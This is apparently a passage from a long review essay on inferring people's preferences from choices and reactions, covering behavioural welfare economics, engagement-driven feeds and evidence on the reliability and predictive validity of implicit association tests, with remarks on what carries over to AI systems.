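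Similarly, someone who always shares when asked may be happy to share, or may share only to avoid feeling guilty and would rather not be asked. Economists usually set such cases aside by assuming that the value of an outcome does not depend on what else was available, which Kőszegi and Rabin call menu independence. This assumption is often reasonable, but choices alone cannot confirm it. It is doubtful for social media feeds, because a feed determines which temptations people face.

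Kőszegi and Rabin show that, under reasonable assumptions, behaviour can reveal people's mistakes as well as their preferences. In one example, a person bets on coin flips for money. After three heads in a row they bet on tails, and after three tails they bet on heads, even when the prize for doing so is lower. If we assume that they prefer more money and do not otherwise care how the coin lands, they must mistakenly believe that a streak makes the other side more likely.

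Now suppose the prizes are fruit. After three heads, the person turns down a gamble that pays 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails, and takes one that pays 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails. Since they expect tails, they must prefer 4 oranges to 5 apples. Someone who ignored the mistaken belief would find the choice baffling, because the rejected gamble offers more of both fruits. This method works because the assumption about money is hard to dispute, but it is much less obvious whether someone wants to spend another hour watching videos.

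### A criterion that never overrules a choice

Bernheim and Rangel try to preserve as much of revealed preference as possible without claiming to know what people are really after. They separate the options in front of a person from the circumstances of the choice, such as the time of day, the wording or which option is the default. An option $x$ counts as better than $y$ only if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available, whatever the circumstances:

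$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \notin C(X,d) \ \text{ for every } (X,d) \in G \text{ with } x,y \in X$$

Here $X$ is the set of options, $d$ stands for the circumstances, and $C(X,d)$ contains the options the person is willing to choose. $G$ is the set of choice situations we have decided to count.

Suppose a night-shift worker gets a snack at midnight. If they order it at noon they pick fruit, and if they order it at midnight they pick cake. They never take a cracker when fruit or cake is available. The criterion gives different answers depending on which choices we count:

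| Choices that count | Fruit or cake? | Fruit or cracker? |
|---|---|---|
| Noon and midnight | no verdict | fruit is better |
| Noon only | fruit is better | fruit is better |
| Midnight only | cake is better | fruit is better |

Real people behave somewhat like this. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment in which workers chose snacks to receive at a set time a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day.

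The criterion has some attractive properties. It never ranks an available alternative above an option that someone freely chose in a situation that counts, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other criterion with this property ranks more pairs of options. Its rankings also never form a cycle. Thoma imagines a flat-hunter who prefers D to C, E to D and C to E when comparing the flats in pairs. If they pick E when they see all three, the criterion ranks E above D and D above C, but leaves E and C unranked because they have chosen each when the other was available.

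However, the criterion cannot rank the options in many of the cases that matter. If a worker chooses cake over fruit once at midnight, the criterion cannot rank fruit above cake, however often the worker chooses fruit. It also cannot rank the two for the canteen customer who takes cake on 73% of days. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion gives nearly the same answers as the traditional one when people's choices stray only slightly from their best option. That result helps with someone who saves £98 a month instead of £100, but not with a choice between options as different as fruit and cake.

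### What could justify discarding a choice?

To get more verdicts, we have to discard some choices. One could argue that the worker judges best at noon, when the cake is too far away to tempt them, or that they judge best at midnight, because at noon they cannot properly imagine being hungry. Bernheim and Rangel say that patterns of choice cannot settle this dispute.

Letting the worker decide which choice should stand does not settle the question either. They would have to decide before midnight, while the cake is still far away, so their decision would share any bias in the noon choice. We could ask them which method of choosing to use, but then we would need a reason to trust that answer, and the same problem would repeat without end.

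Bernheim and Rangel propose discarding choices that people made without correctly understanding their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look left before crossing, when the traffic is coming from the right. Their stepping out doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. Evidence that someone misunderstood can come from a test of their knowledge, a brain scan, or their own statement that they overlooked something. Bernheim and Rangel insist that such evidence should only help decide which choices to count, not replace choices. Under their proposal, though, a person's stated judgment can still be a reason to discard a choice as evidence of what they prefer.

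This works well for the tourists but not for the night-shift worker, who can see the cake and knows what it is. For addictive drugs, Bernheim and Rangel argue that cues associated with past use disrupt the brain's system for predicting rewards, so we should discard choices people make around those cues. To extend this argument to cake or short videos, an engineer would need similar evidence that something had gone wrong, beyond the fact that people chose them.

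Other inconsistencies are even harder to resolve. In one experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of \$3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it wanted \$7.12. Both groups had the same options, but losing a mug seems worse than not gaining one. Neither group had misunderstood anything, and their behaviour doesn't show which price is right.

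### The search for an inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists take a bolder approach, which Hausman calls preference purification. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without making them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging people towards better choices, describe the ideal as what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. In their best-known example, cafeteria customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. Someone has to arrange the food, and Thaler and Sunstein think the manager should arrange it to make customers better off by the customers' own judgment.

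Other economists have tried to purify preferences mathematically. In one proposal, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky treatments. The doctor fits those answers with a statistical model that includes common biases, such as misjudging probabilities and giving too much weight to losses. The doctor then sets the biases to zero and chooses whatever the corrected model recommends. This closely resembles attempts in machine learning to write known biases into a model of human behaviour.

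Infante and colleagues object that purification treats people as though each had a perfectly rational agent inside them, trapped in a shell of faulty psychology. In their example, Joe picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory, knowledge and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But there may be no correct way to weigh health against enjoyment, in which case reasoning can't tell him which to choose. He may still feel drawn to whichever is at the front, and he makes no error by taking it. If so, Joe has no hidden preference for economists to recover.

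These economists accept that some choices are mistakes. People often fail to choose the cheapest energy tariff, although the energy is identical and they would surely rather pay less. Tariffs can be ranked objectively by cost, but there is no such ranking of cake and fruit to compare people's choices with.

The statistician Leonard Savage famously corrected his own preferences. He preferred a certain \$500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of \$2.5 million, an 89% chance of \$500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of \$2.5 million to an 11% chance of \$500,000. Together, these preferences violate his own theory of rational choice. When he rewrote all the gambles as draws from the same hundred lottery tickets, he saw that the two choices differed only in what 89 of the tickets paid, and that those tickets paid the same whichever option he took. He then changed his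 mind about the second choice. A defender of purification can say that Savage discovered what he had wanted all along. Infante and colleagues think instead that the theory required his preferences to be consistent, but he had to decide for himself which one to give up.

Hausman replied that we can identify some mistakes without assuming an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can conclude that he would be better off with fruit. *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) answers that regret depends on context too. Joe regrets the cake when he looks at his waistline in the mirror. If he had been unable to buy the cake when he was hungry, he might have regretted that instead. He may sincerely care about his health, about small pleasures, and about not being a slave to his own resolutions. If we decide that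 his view at the mirror is the right one, we are favoring it over the view he has when he is hungry.

If researchers use regret to judge implicit signals, but ask people about it only in the evening or only after a binge, they may be measuring the context in which they asked.

Thoma offers the defenders a better reply, though she thinks it still fails. Purified preferences could be the preferences a person ought to have, given everything they want and care about, even if those preferences don't exist in anyone's mind. But what people care about is often vague. Someone looking for a flat may want a short commute, tasteful fixtures and nature nearby without having settled how to trade these off. Even if rationality requires them to settle on precise preferences, it does not determine which ones. Until they do, there may be no fact about which flat is better for them. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion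 avoids this problem because it does not have to rank every pair of options.

Thoma and Infante et al. give good reasons to doubt that inconsistency alone is evidence of a mistake. Purification is most convincing when a person has a clear aim and chooses a bad way of achieving it, as the tourist and the energy customer do. It is much less convincing when the aim changes with hunger or the arrangement of a counter, and many of the behaviours that platforms record reflect aims that change in this way.

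### The impulsive self on a feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, apply the idea of conflicting selves to online platforms. They model a platform that sincerely wants to make its users better off, unlike the platforms critics often accuse of putting profit first, but that can observe only engagement. Each user has an impulsive self, which consumes whatever is tempting, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead and cares whether the time was well spent.

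A simplified version shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a feed begins with several videos that are each worth 3 to the reflective self, who could get 1 from spending the same time elsewhere. After that, the videos are worth nothing, and the reflective self wants to leave. But each new video tempts the impulsive self into watching it with probability $p$, and the user leaves only when one fails to tempt them. On average they watch $p/(1-p)$ extra videos, each taking time that would be worth 1 elsewhere.

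| Worthwhile videos | $p$ | Average number watched | Net value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 11 | 19 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 19 | 11 |
| 18 | 0.50 | 19 | 35 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 34 | −4 |

Starting from the feed in the top row, the platform can raise the average from 11 videos to 19 in two ways. Making the videos more tempting leaves the user worse off, while finding more videos worth watching leaves the user much better off. The platform sees the same average either way. In their general model, Kleinberg and colleagues also find that whether more engagement is good for users depends on what the platform changed to get it.

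In the bottom row, the user watches the most and gets the least. Someone who expected this would do better never to open the app, so deleting it or staying away for a month can carry information that viewing time does not. (Field studies have tried to measure such gaps between engagement and what users say they value.)

To help its users, a platform would have to both distinguish their impulsive selves from their reflective ones and aim to serve the reflective ones. *Steering Fallible Consumers*, a paper by Kőszegi with Paul Heidhues and Mats Köster, analyses online intermediaries that direct consumers towards products they are likely to buy. This steering typically harms consumers when the intermediary has good information about their mistakes.

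The model counts only the reflective self's values. Infante and colleagues could object that this self is another inner rational agent. If the impulsive self's enjoyment of each extra video also counted, and was worth 1, the extra videos would have no net effect on the user's welfare, and all three feeds with ten worthwhile videos would be equally good. The model therefore shows that engagement can mislead a platform if the reflective self is right, but neither the model nor any amount of engagement data can show that it is.

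### Whose reactions count?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that this whole debate gives preferences too large a role. A preference is a ranking of one thing above another, but people also think about what they value through concepts such as kindness, taste and loyalty, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. Preferences leave out much of what these concepts express, however well we measure them. A reward model leaves out even more because it reduces everything to a single score, which assumes that people can always trade one value against another. That score wouldn't show the flat-hunter's uncertainty about commutes and nature. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing several values separately, or leaving some pairs of options unranked, much as Bernheim and Rangel do.

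They also criticise the way developers use stated judgments. When raters decide which of two answers is more helpful or less harmful, they apply a particular standard, but developers often treat the result as what the raters prefer overall. A rater can agree that a polite refusal is the more appropriate answer and still wish the system had given the other one. Switching from clicks to ratings would not fix this unless the system also recorded which question the raters had answered.

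They propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its role, such as the standards of a good assistant, and letting everyone with a stake in the system negotiate them. A good human assistant doesn't treat an employer's every impulse as an instruction, but also doesn't overrule the employer whenever they seem impulsive. Someone still needs the authority to decide who has a stake, and what happens when a user disagrees with the standard the group has agreed on.

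Alternatively, each user could say which of their own reactions count. A user could tell a video app to ignore whatever they watch after midnight. This seems better than letting the company decide in secret, and the user can explain their reasons. But a user who sets that rule at noon may disagree with it at midnight. The approach does not satisfy Infante and colleagues, who point out that people's ideas about their true selves may also depend on context.

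Beshears and colleagues suggest a cautious policy for governments that could also work for an AI assistant. They would let an institution give advice when several measures of people's interests agree, as long as people remain free to ignore it. When the measures conflict, they would leave people alone. If the night-shift worker chooses fruit at noon, regrets the cake the next day and has asked for help with eating better, the assistant could make fruit the default and still bring cake on request. The worker could therefore still choose cake at midnight, which some users would not want. A user who wanted the assistant to refuse would have to say so in advance, and the assistant would have to decide whether to keep refusing if the user tried to withdraw that instruction.

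## How reliable and predictive implicit attitude tests are

For about thirty years, psychologists have tried to infer people's attitudes from their speed or errors on a task instead of asking about them, using tests called indirect measures. This is psychology's longest attempt to learn from involuntary signals, as a developer does when training an AI system on them. Researchers have compared the results with what people say, what they do and how they score when they retake the test.

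Racial prejudice was the main reason for trying to measure attitudes implicitly. *Taking Stock of Explicit and Implicit Prejudice* recounts that open racism was normal in the United States a century ago and that the civil rights movement led to widespread condemnation of it. According to *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism*, openly prejudiced attitudes have declined since the 1960s, yet large racial disparities remain. One possible explanation is that people were hiding their prejudice or did not know they had it. A test of reactions might reveal such prejudice, which surveys can't easily detect.

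### Sorting faces and words

The best-known indirect measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. Faces and words appear one at a time on a screen, and the person sorts each one as fast as possible by pressing a left or right key. The race version has seven blocks:

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Black faces | White faces |
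| 2 | 20 | good words | bad words |
| 3 and 4 | 20 + 40 | Black faces and good words | White faces and bad words |
| 5 | 20 | White faces | Black faces |
| 6 and 7 | 20 + 40 | White faces and good words | Black faces and bad words |

Blocks 1, 2 and 5 are practice. Researchers compare a person's speed in blocks 3 and 4 with their speed in blocks 6 and 7, and randomise which pairing comes first. If the person is faster when White faces share a key with good words, researchers infer more positive associations with White people than with Black people.

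The result is a D score:

$$D = \frac{M_{\text{Black+good}} - M_{\text{White+good}}}{S}$$

Each $M$ is the person's average response time under one pairing, and $S$ is the standard deviation of their response times across both. Someone who averages 850 milliseconds under the first pairing and 700 under the second, with a standard deviation of 300, gets a D score of 0.5. Dividing by $S$ stops slow people from getting extreme scores just because all their times are long. In *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, Axt, Buttrick and Feng (2023) discarded responses slower than 10 seconds or faster than 0.4 seconds before calculating scores. They also excluded anyone who answered in under 0.3 seconds on more than a tenth of trials, because 0.3 seconds is too short to read the word and respond.

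Other indirect measures vary the task. In the single-category IAT, people sort faces from only one group along with the good and bad words. In evaluative priming, a face appears for a fifth of a second before each word, and researchers check whether the face makes people sort the word faster or slower. In the affect misattribution procedure, the face comes before an unfamiliar symbol, and people say whether they find the symbol pleasant.

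If these tasks all measured the same attitude well, their scores would agree. But Axt, Buttrick and Feng found a correlation of only 0.26 between the IAT and the single-category IAT, and none between the single-category IAT and evaluative priming. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no relation.) The tasks can also give quite different impressions of the same population. The volunteers in that study had an average race IAT score of 0.35, which indicates a preference for White people. On the single-category version, the average volunteer had more positive than negative associations with Black people. Both results could be true, since people can like one group and still prefer another.

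It is also unclear how automatic the reactions are. According to an analysis of 109,000 test sessions on 39 topics, reported in Dolan's *New study challenges the core assumption* (2026), IAT scores depend more on people's conscious efforts to avoid mistakes than on automatic associations. Chicago Booth Review's *Are You Biased, or Just Cautious?* discusses the same explanation. For example, someone who finds one pairing awkward may slow down to get it right, which raises their score.

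People can also manage the impression they make on these tests. A review by Olivier Corneille and Bertram Gawronski, discussed in Inzlicht's *The Great Implicit Bias Bamboozle*, found no compelling evidence that indirect measures are less sensitive to social context than self-reports. Scores shift with the experimenter's race and with whether people take the test in private, and people can fake them.

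### How much one score tells us about one person

Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same person the same score, usually reported as the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. A 2020 review by Greenwald and Calvin Lai put the average for the IAT at about 0.5. Axt, Buttrick and Feng found 0.35 for the IAT, 0.39 for the single-category version and 0.13 for evaluative priming. Responses within one session of the race IAT were much more consistent, at 0.81. Something such as tiredness or a way of approaching the task may therefore affect responses throughout one session and then change before the next.

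Self-reports are not perfectly stable either. In *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (2021), the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, a persistent critic of the IAT, discusses a study of more than 3,000 medical students. The students took a race IAT and rated their warmth towards each group three times over six years. The correlations between occasions were 0.43–0.52 for the ratings and 0.37–0.40 for the IAT.

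To see what such figures mean for one person, we can use the standard error of measurement:

$$SE_m = SD \times \sqrt{1 - r}$$

$SD$ is the standard deviation of scores across people, and $r$ is the reliability. If $SD$ is 0.4 and $r$ is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.28. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±0.55, so a person who scores 0.35 could have a true score from −0.20 to 0.90. Project Implicit, the non-profit that runs the test online, used to tell visitors that 0.15 meant a weak bias, 0.35 a moderate one and 0.65 a strong one. By those cutoffs, the interval runs from a weak preference for Black people to a strong preference for White people.

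The formula assumes that everyone's score is equally precise, which is unlikely. Cummins and Hussey (2026), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, estimated a separate interval for each person. They drew 2,000 random samples from the person's own responses, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score each time. The spread of the recalculated scores shows how much the result depends on a few lucky or unlucky key presses. Their data covered six indirect measures, each taken by between 6,000 and 7,300 people, on race, politics and self-esteem. For the race IAT, they found these intervals:

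| D score | Project Implicit's old label | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no bias | −0.38 to 0.38 |
| 0.15 | weak bias | −0.21 to 0.51 |
| 0.35 | moderate bias | 0.02 to 0.68 |
| 0.65 | strong bias | 0.36 to 0.94 |

Someone told they had no bias could have had a moderate bias in either direction. Project Implicit has since changed its feedback. These intervals are narrower than ±0.55 because they reflect only the noise within one session, not how a person's score changes between sessions.

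The IAT was still the most precise of the six tests. Cummins and Hussey could tell a person's score apart from neutral 58 percentage points more often with the IAT than with evaluative priming, so the rate was at least 58% for the IAT and at most 42% for priming. They could tell two people's scores apart 43 points more often with the IAT than with the go/no-go association task, in which people press a key for some items and hold back for others. The go/no-go rate was therefore at most 57% of pairs.

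To tell people apart, a measure needs intervals that are narrow relative to the spread of people's scores. When Cummins and Hussey put all six measures on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical interval was 0.17 wide for evaluative priming and 0.21 for the IAT. But priming scores were so close together that each interval covered more of the range people scored in than an IAT interval did.

### Three reviews of whether the scores predict behaviour

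Noisy scores can still be useful if they predict what people do. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), by Greenwald and colleagues, was the first large review to check this, combining 122 research reports covering 14,900 people. IAT scores had an average correlation of 0.27 with behaviour, judgments or bodily responses, compared with 0.36 for self-reports. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation explained, so IAT scores explained about 7% and self-reports about 13%.

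The order reversed in the 32 samples that concerned behaviour between Black and White people, where the IAT's correlation was 0.24 and that of self-reports was 0.12. This was encouraging for anyone who wants to learn from reactions, because the IAT did better on a topic where people have reason to hide what they think.

In 2013 Frederick Oswald and colleagues reviewed the evidence on race and ethnicity again. They found an average correlation of only about 0.15 between IAT scores and outcomes, and concluded that the IAT predicted no better than simple self-reports. The two teams drew on many of the same studies, but Greenwald's team left out results where theory gave no reason to expect a correlation, while Oswald's team included them. Leaving them out can make the test look more predictive than it is if researchers decide what they expected after seeing the data, but including them can bring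 in outcomes that no sensible measure of prejudice would predict.

Benedek Kurdi and colleagues published a larger review in 2019, covering 217 reports and about 36,000 people. They corrected for random measurement error and estimated incremental validity, which is how much a measure adds to a prediction that already uses another measure. The IAT uniquely explained about 2% of the variation in behaviour. Results depended heavily on how researchers ran the study. The predicted correlation was 0.37 for studies with all the favourable features, such as an outcome that compared two groups directly, and 0.02 for studies with none of them. On his blog Replication Index, Schimmack quotes another 2019 review's description of the test's incremental validity as "negligible".

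Schimmack points out that the 2% describes a perfectly reliable IAT, so actual IAT scores explain less. He also objects that Kurdi and colleagues did not correct for journals' preference for positive results. One study they included reported a correlation of 0.58 between IAT scores and brain activity in just 12 people. Schimmack estimates that only a fifth of the variation in race IAT scores reflects the attitude. If so, the correlation between the attitude itself and brain activity would have to be 0.58 divided by the square root of 0.2, or 1.30, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

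He found similar warning signs in research on IATs about death and suicide, which some defenders cite as a case where people's reactions reveal what they will not say. Five of eight studies found that the test significantly improved predictions of suicide attempts. But the studies were small, with an average of 15 attempts each, and he calculated that they should have found a significant improvement only about 42% of the time. This suggests that some studies without a significant result were never published.

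### One large test with 250 outcomes

Axt, Buttrick and Feng reduced the problem of selective publication by running a single large study. Nearly 121,000 volunteers at Project Implicit took one or more sessions. In each session, they received one of ten topics at random, such as age, race or weight, and one of four indirect measures. They also answered five direct questions about their attitudes and 25 questions that served as outcomes.

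The IAT's average correlation with the 250 outcomes was 0.079, which explains about 0.6% of the variation. The correlation was 0.21 for sexuality and close to zero for gender and science. The single-category IAT had a slightly higher average correlation, at 0.098, and evaluative priming had the lowest, at 0.028. Adding the single-category IAT to self-reports significantly improved prediction for 64% of the outcomes, compared with 35% for the ordinary IAT.

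That advantage probably came from a closer match between the test and the outcomes. Most of the outcomes concerned only the stigmatised group, such as older people, but an ordinary IAT score also depends on reactions to the comparison group, such as younger people. Rescoring the IAT using only the quarter of trials that showed the stigmatised group raised the share of outcomes it reliably predicted from 60% to 75%.

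An important limitation of the study is that its outcomes were also answers to questions, on topics such as policies, past contact and how people expected to react. This gives self-reports an advantage and could hide whatever the IAT adds to predictions of spontaneous behaviour such as body language.

### A study designed by both sides

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes how researchers who disagree can break deadlocks like this one by designing a study together to test their competing predictions. Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*. The thirteen researchers included Eric Uhlmann, who had worked on the 2009 review, and Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock, who had worked on the 2013 review.

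One study of 2,114 White Americans used four indirect measures, four self-report measures and four laboratory tasks in which people could discriminate. One task involved trusting a partner with money. The indirect measures were the IAT, the single-category IAT, evaluative priming and the affect misattribution procedure.

The team used structural equation models, which treat each score as a noisy measure of something that can't be observed directly. The models estimate an implicit attitude from what the four indirect measures have in common, an explicit attitude from the self-reports, and a tendency to discriminate from the four tasks. They then estimate how well the two attitudes predict that tendency. The team repeated the analysis many times, making different reasonable choices each time, to check that the answer did not depend on a few arbitrary decisions.

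Self-reports explained about 45% of the variation in the tendency to discriminate, and the indirect measures explained about 2.5% more. Self-reports were far better predictors than the timed indirect measures, even though people have good reason to lie about this subject.

The 45% refers to the tendency inferred with the model, not to what a participant did on a single task. The individual tasks were unreliable, and the raw correlations between the race IAT and the four tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.14.

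There was some evidence that the indirect measures predicted behavior better for people who scored low on executive function (roughly, the ability to control one's thoughts and actions) or had little motivation to control prejudice. This makes sense if people override their first reactions when they are able and willing to. But it is a difficulty for anyone who wants to infer values from reactions, because someone who works hard not to act on a prejudice presumably values fairness, and such people's reactions seem to be a worse guide even to what they do.

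The collaborators accept that their results support both an optimistic and a pessimistic reading. On the optimistic reading, indirect measures reliably correlate with socially important behaviour and explain something that self-reports do not. A small effect could also add up if it influences many decisions about the same people. On the pessimistic reading, 2.5% is a small result after three decades of work, and it comes from laboratory tasks that may not resemble hiring or policing. The collaborators all want to test next whether the results hold in organisations where people are accountable for their decisions. People there may also be less candid in a questionnaire than they were in this study.

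### Two thermometers in the sun

Schimmack thinks that even the 2.5% is doubtful. In *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?*, a post on Replication Index, he points out that two of the indirect measures share little of their variation with the model's implicit attitude: less than 1% for evaluative priming and about 6% for the affect misattribution procedure. The model's implicit attitude is therefore mostly what the two IATs have in common.

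The two IATs are nearly the same task. Some people may do well or badly on both because they are cautious or slow to switch between rules, which would make the scores agree even if neither test measured prejudice. Psychologists call this shared method variance. In *Willful Incompetence* (2025), Schimmack compares the tests to two thermometers left in direct sunlight, which agree with each other better than with one in the shade because the sun distorts both readings.

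He has some evidence for this. If the two IATs measured prejudice better than the affect misattribution procedure, they should also predict discrimination better. But the race IAT's average correlation with the four tasks was 0.08, compared with 0.10 for the affect misattribution procedure. The published model also allowed for method variance between similar self-report scales, but not between the IATs.

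In the published model, the correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes was 0.41, which suggests that they are fairly distinct. When Schimmack instead assumed that the IAT and the affect misattribution procedure were equally valid, the correlation rose to about 0.74, with a 95% interval of 0.56–0.92. On his figures, the tests mostly measure an attitude that people can report, although the interval excludes 1, so something distinct may remain. In *Open Science Requires Open Admission of Mistakes* (2026), he writes that the journal's editor declined to correct the article and that Axt did not answer his email.

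A related objection is that unreliable measures undermine claims of incremental validity, meaning claims that one measure improves on the predictions of another (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016). If a questionnaire captures an attitude imperfectly, a second measure of the same attitude will improve the prediction without detecting anything new. Feraco (2025), in *On the predictive power of implicit measures of racial attitudes*, demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated people, each with one attitude that influences their behaviour and two noisy measures of it. Both measures are significant predictors, although they capture only that one attitude.

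Structural equation models correct for random noise, but Feraco argues that the collaborators should also have allowed for a general racial attitude underlying both the implicit and the explicit one. When he added it, the implicit part no longer significantly predicted discrimination. I would not put much weight on this second result, and the simulation is more convincing. The model he prints infers the general attitude only from the implicit and explicit ones and then lets all three predict behaviour, which leaves more unknown quantities than the data can determine.

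Results can depend heavily on the choice of model, as an earlier dispute shows. Michelangelo Vianello, who later joined the adversarial collaboration, and Yoav Bar-Anan analysed the same data on political attitudes and past voting as Schimmack. On a scale where 0 means no effect, their model estimated an effect of 0.66 for implicit attitudes and 0.10 for explicit ones, while Schimmack's estimated 0.11 for implicit attitudes and 0.71 for explicit ones. The two attitudes correlated at about 0.9 in Vianello and Bar-Anan's model, so a small change in assumptions can shift the estimated effect from one to the other.

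### Persons, situations and crowds

Greenwald and his collaborator Mahzarin Banaji, who defend the IAT, once described it as a window into a part of the mind that questions cannot reach. They now make the more modest claim that it measures how strongly people associate concepts. Kurdi and colleagues also defend the test, saying that a close relation between implicit and explicit attitudes fits many researchers' understanding of them. Schimmack answers that if the two are nearly the same, a questionnaire is cheaper.

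Kurdi and colleagues also argue that attitudes arise from an interaction between a person and a situation, so we should not expect scores to stay the same. Schimmack replies that in the study of medical students, IAT scores correlated as strongly over the whole six years as over shorter periods. Scores also correlated only slightly better with warmth ratings from the same day (0.19–0.20) than with ratings from years earlier (0.17–0.19). This looks like a stable attitude measured with a lot of noise. But the situation could influence IAT scores without influencing the ratings, and these figures would not distinguish that influence from noise.

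In 2017 Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg proposed a different explanation, which they called the bias of crowds. On their view, a score mostly reflects which associations come to mind at a particular place and time. Individuals' scores fluctuate, but the average for a city or a state is stable because the surroundings are stable. Dolan notes in *Direct self-reports outperform implicit bias tests in predicting race-related behavior* (2026) that sceptics suspect the tests detect general cultural knowledge instead of personal prejudice. This common criticism fits the theory, and it is not an objection to using the tests to study a culture.

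Group averages are much more precise than individual scores. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average of 1,000 people has a 95% interval of about ±0.025, compared with ±0.55 for one person. *The Science of Implicit Race Bias* (Morehouse and Banaji, 2024) treats links between regions' average scores and important social outcomes as new evidence that the test is valid.

Regions differ in many ways besides their average test scores, so a correlation between scores and outcomes does not show that the associations cause the outcomes. Averaging also does not remove an error that people share. If everyone in a region takes the test more cautiously than people elsewhere, the region's average will be wrong no matter how many people are tested.

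Self-reports can also track changes in a population's attitudes. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* used data from 2.5 million Americans to show that several biases grew between 2021 and 2024 after declining for years. For the topics that changed most, including sexuality and race, self-reported bias rose by 10–108% and implicit bias by 6–13%. These results would be surprising if people hid growing prejudice when answering questionnaires.

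### What carries over to AI systems

An AI system can collect far more data about each person than a psychologist can. If someone took the IAT ten times and the errors were independent, the interval around their average score would shrink from ±0.55 to about ±0.18. An app may record thousands of reactions from one user in a month, so random noise need not be a serious obstacle.

But noise explains only part of the IAT's weak performance. We can estimate how strongly a perfectly reliable IAT would have correlated with the outcomes in Axt, Buttrick and Feng's study by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the test's reliability. This gives $0.079 / \sqrt{0.35} \approx 0.13$, which would explain less than 2% of the variation in the outcomes.

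Collecting more data does not reduce method effects, which are distortions caused by how something is measured. Clicks and viewing time on the same app may agree because both depend on which item the app puts at the top of the screen, so their agreement does not confirm that users value the item. A safer check would be a measure that depends less on the screen, such as a survey a week later or whether people come back after a break.

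Averaging noisy reactions from a million users can show that a new layout makes people hesitate, but a personalised feed or an assistant depends on conclusions about individual users. An average that looks reliable is little evidence that those conclusions are precise, so their precision has to be measured separately.

The IAT's low correlations should not be assumed to hold for the implicit signals an AI would learn from. The IAT tries to predict things like trust from an artificial sorting task, whereas a shopping app can predict purchases from earlier purchases. A close match between what is measured and what is predicted helps even with the IAT. Axt, Buttrick and Feng cite a study in which a test about one particular fruit predicted people's liking for it better than a test about fruit in general. Response times may also be more informative when a person is choosing between two things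 they care about. Even so, critics could find the IAT's weaknesses only because researchers had asked the same people direct questions and watched how they behaved. A company that records only reactions cannot make that comparison.

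## Experiments comparing what people say with what they choose

Self-reports predicted discrimination better than reaction-time tests did, but they also have faults, which psychologists and economists have studied for decades. The most famous criticism is that people often do not know why they chose something.

### The reasons people give

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. When asked for a reason, they pick a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. If that happens to be the real cause, their answer is correct.

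In one study by Nisbett and Wilson, 52 passers-by examined four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer suggested it. People also reported influences that had no effect. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. They rated the film about as highly as students who watched it without the noise, yet 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

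Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, but add that their own guesses about these influences were no better than the participants'. The stocking experiment is also an extreme case, because the stockings were identical and only something irrelevant could affect the choice.

A traveller may correctly say that they prefer the second itinerary but be mistaken about why. An assistant that relies on the stated reason could then wrongly predict when the preference will change.

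Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people know much more about how they make ordinary choices than this research suggests. American adults made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. The options differed on nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. People then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. For the average person, the correlation between these reports and the weights that best explained their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. A group of 147 decision scientists who read a description of the homes task had predicted 0.44.

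People might have managed this by looking back over their choices and working out the pattern. To check, the researchers showed each person's choices to someone else and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so the people who made the choices knew something the observers could not work out. An AI system could do better than these observers, since the correct weights came from a statistical model of the choices. But that model was fitted to 100 choices, with a full list of the attributes.

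The task made introspection fairly easy, because the researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and about half of those choosing homes used a single attribute. When those people were excluded, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about how introspective people were did not predict who would be accurate. People often seem able to report how they weighed the features in front of them, but not the effect of something they never thought of as a reason, such as where the stockings lay on the table.

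### Defending a choice they did not make

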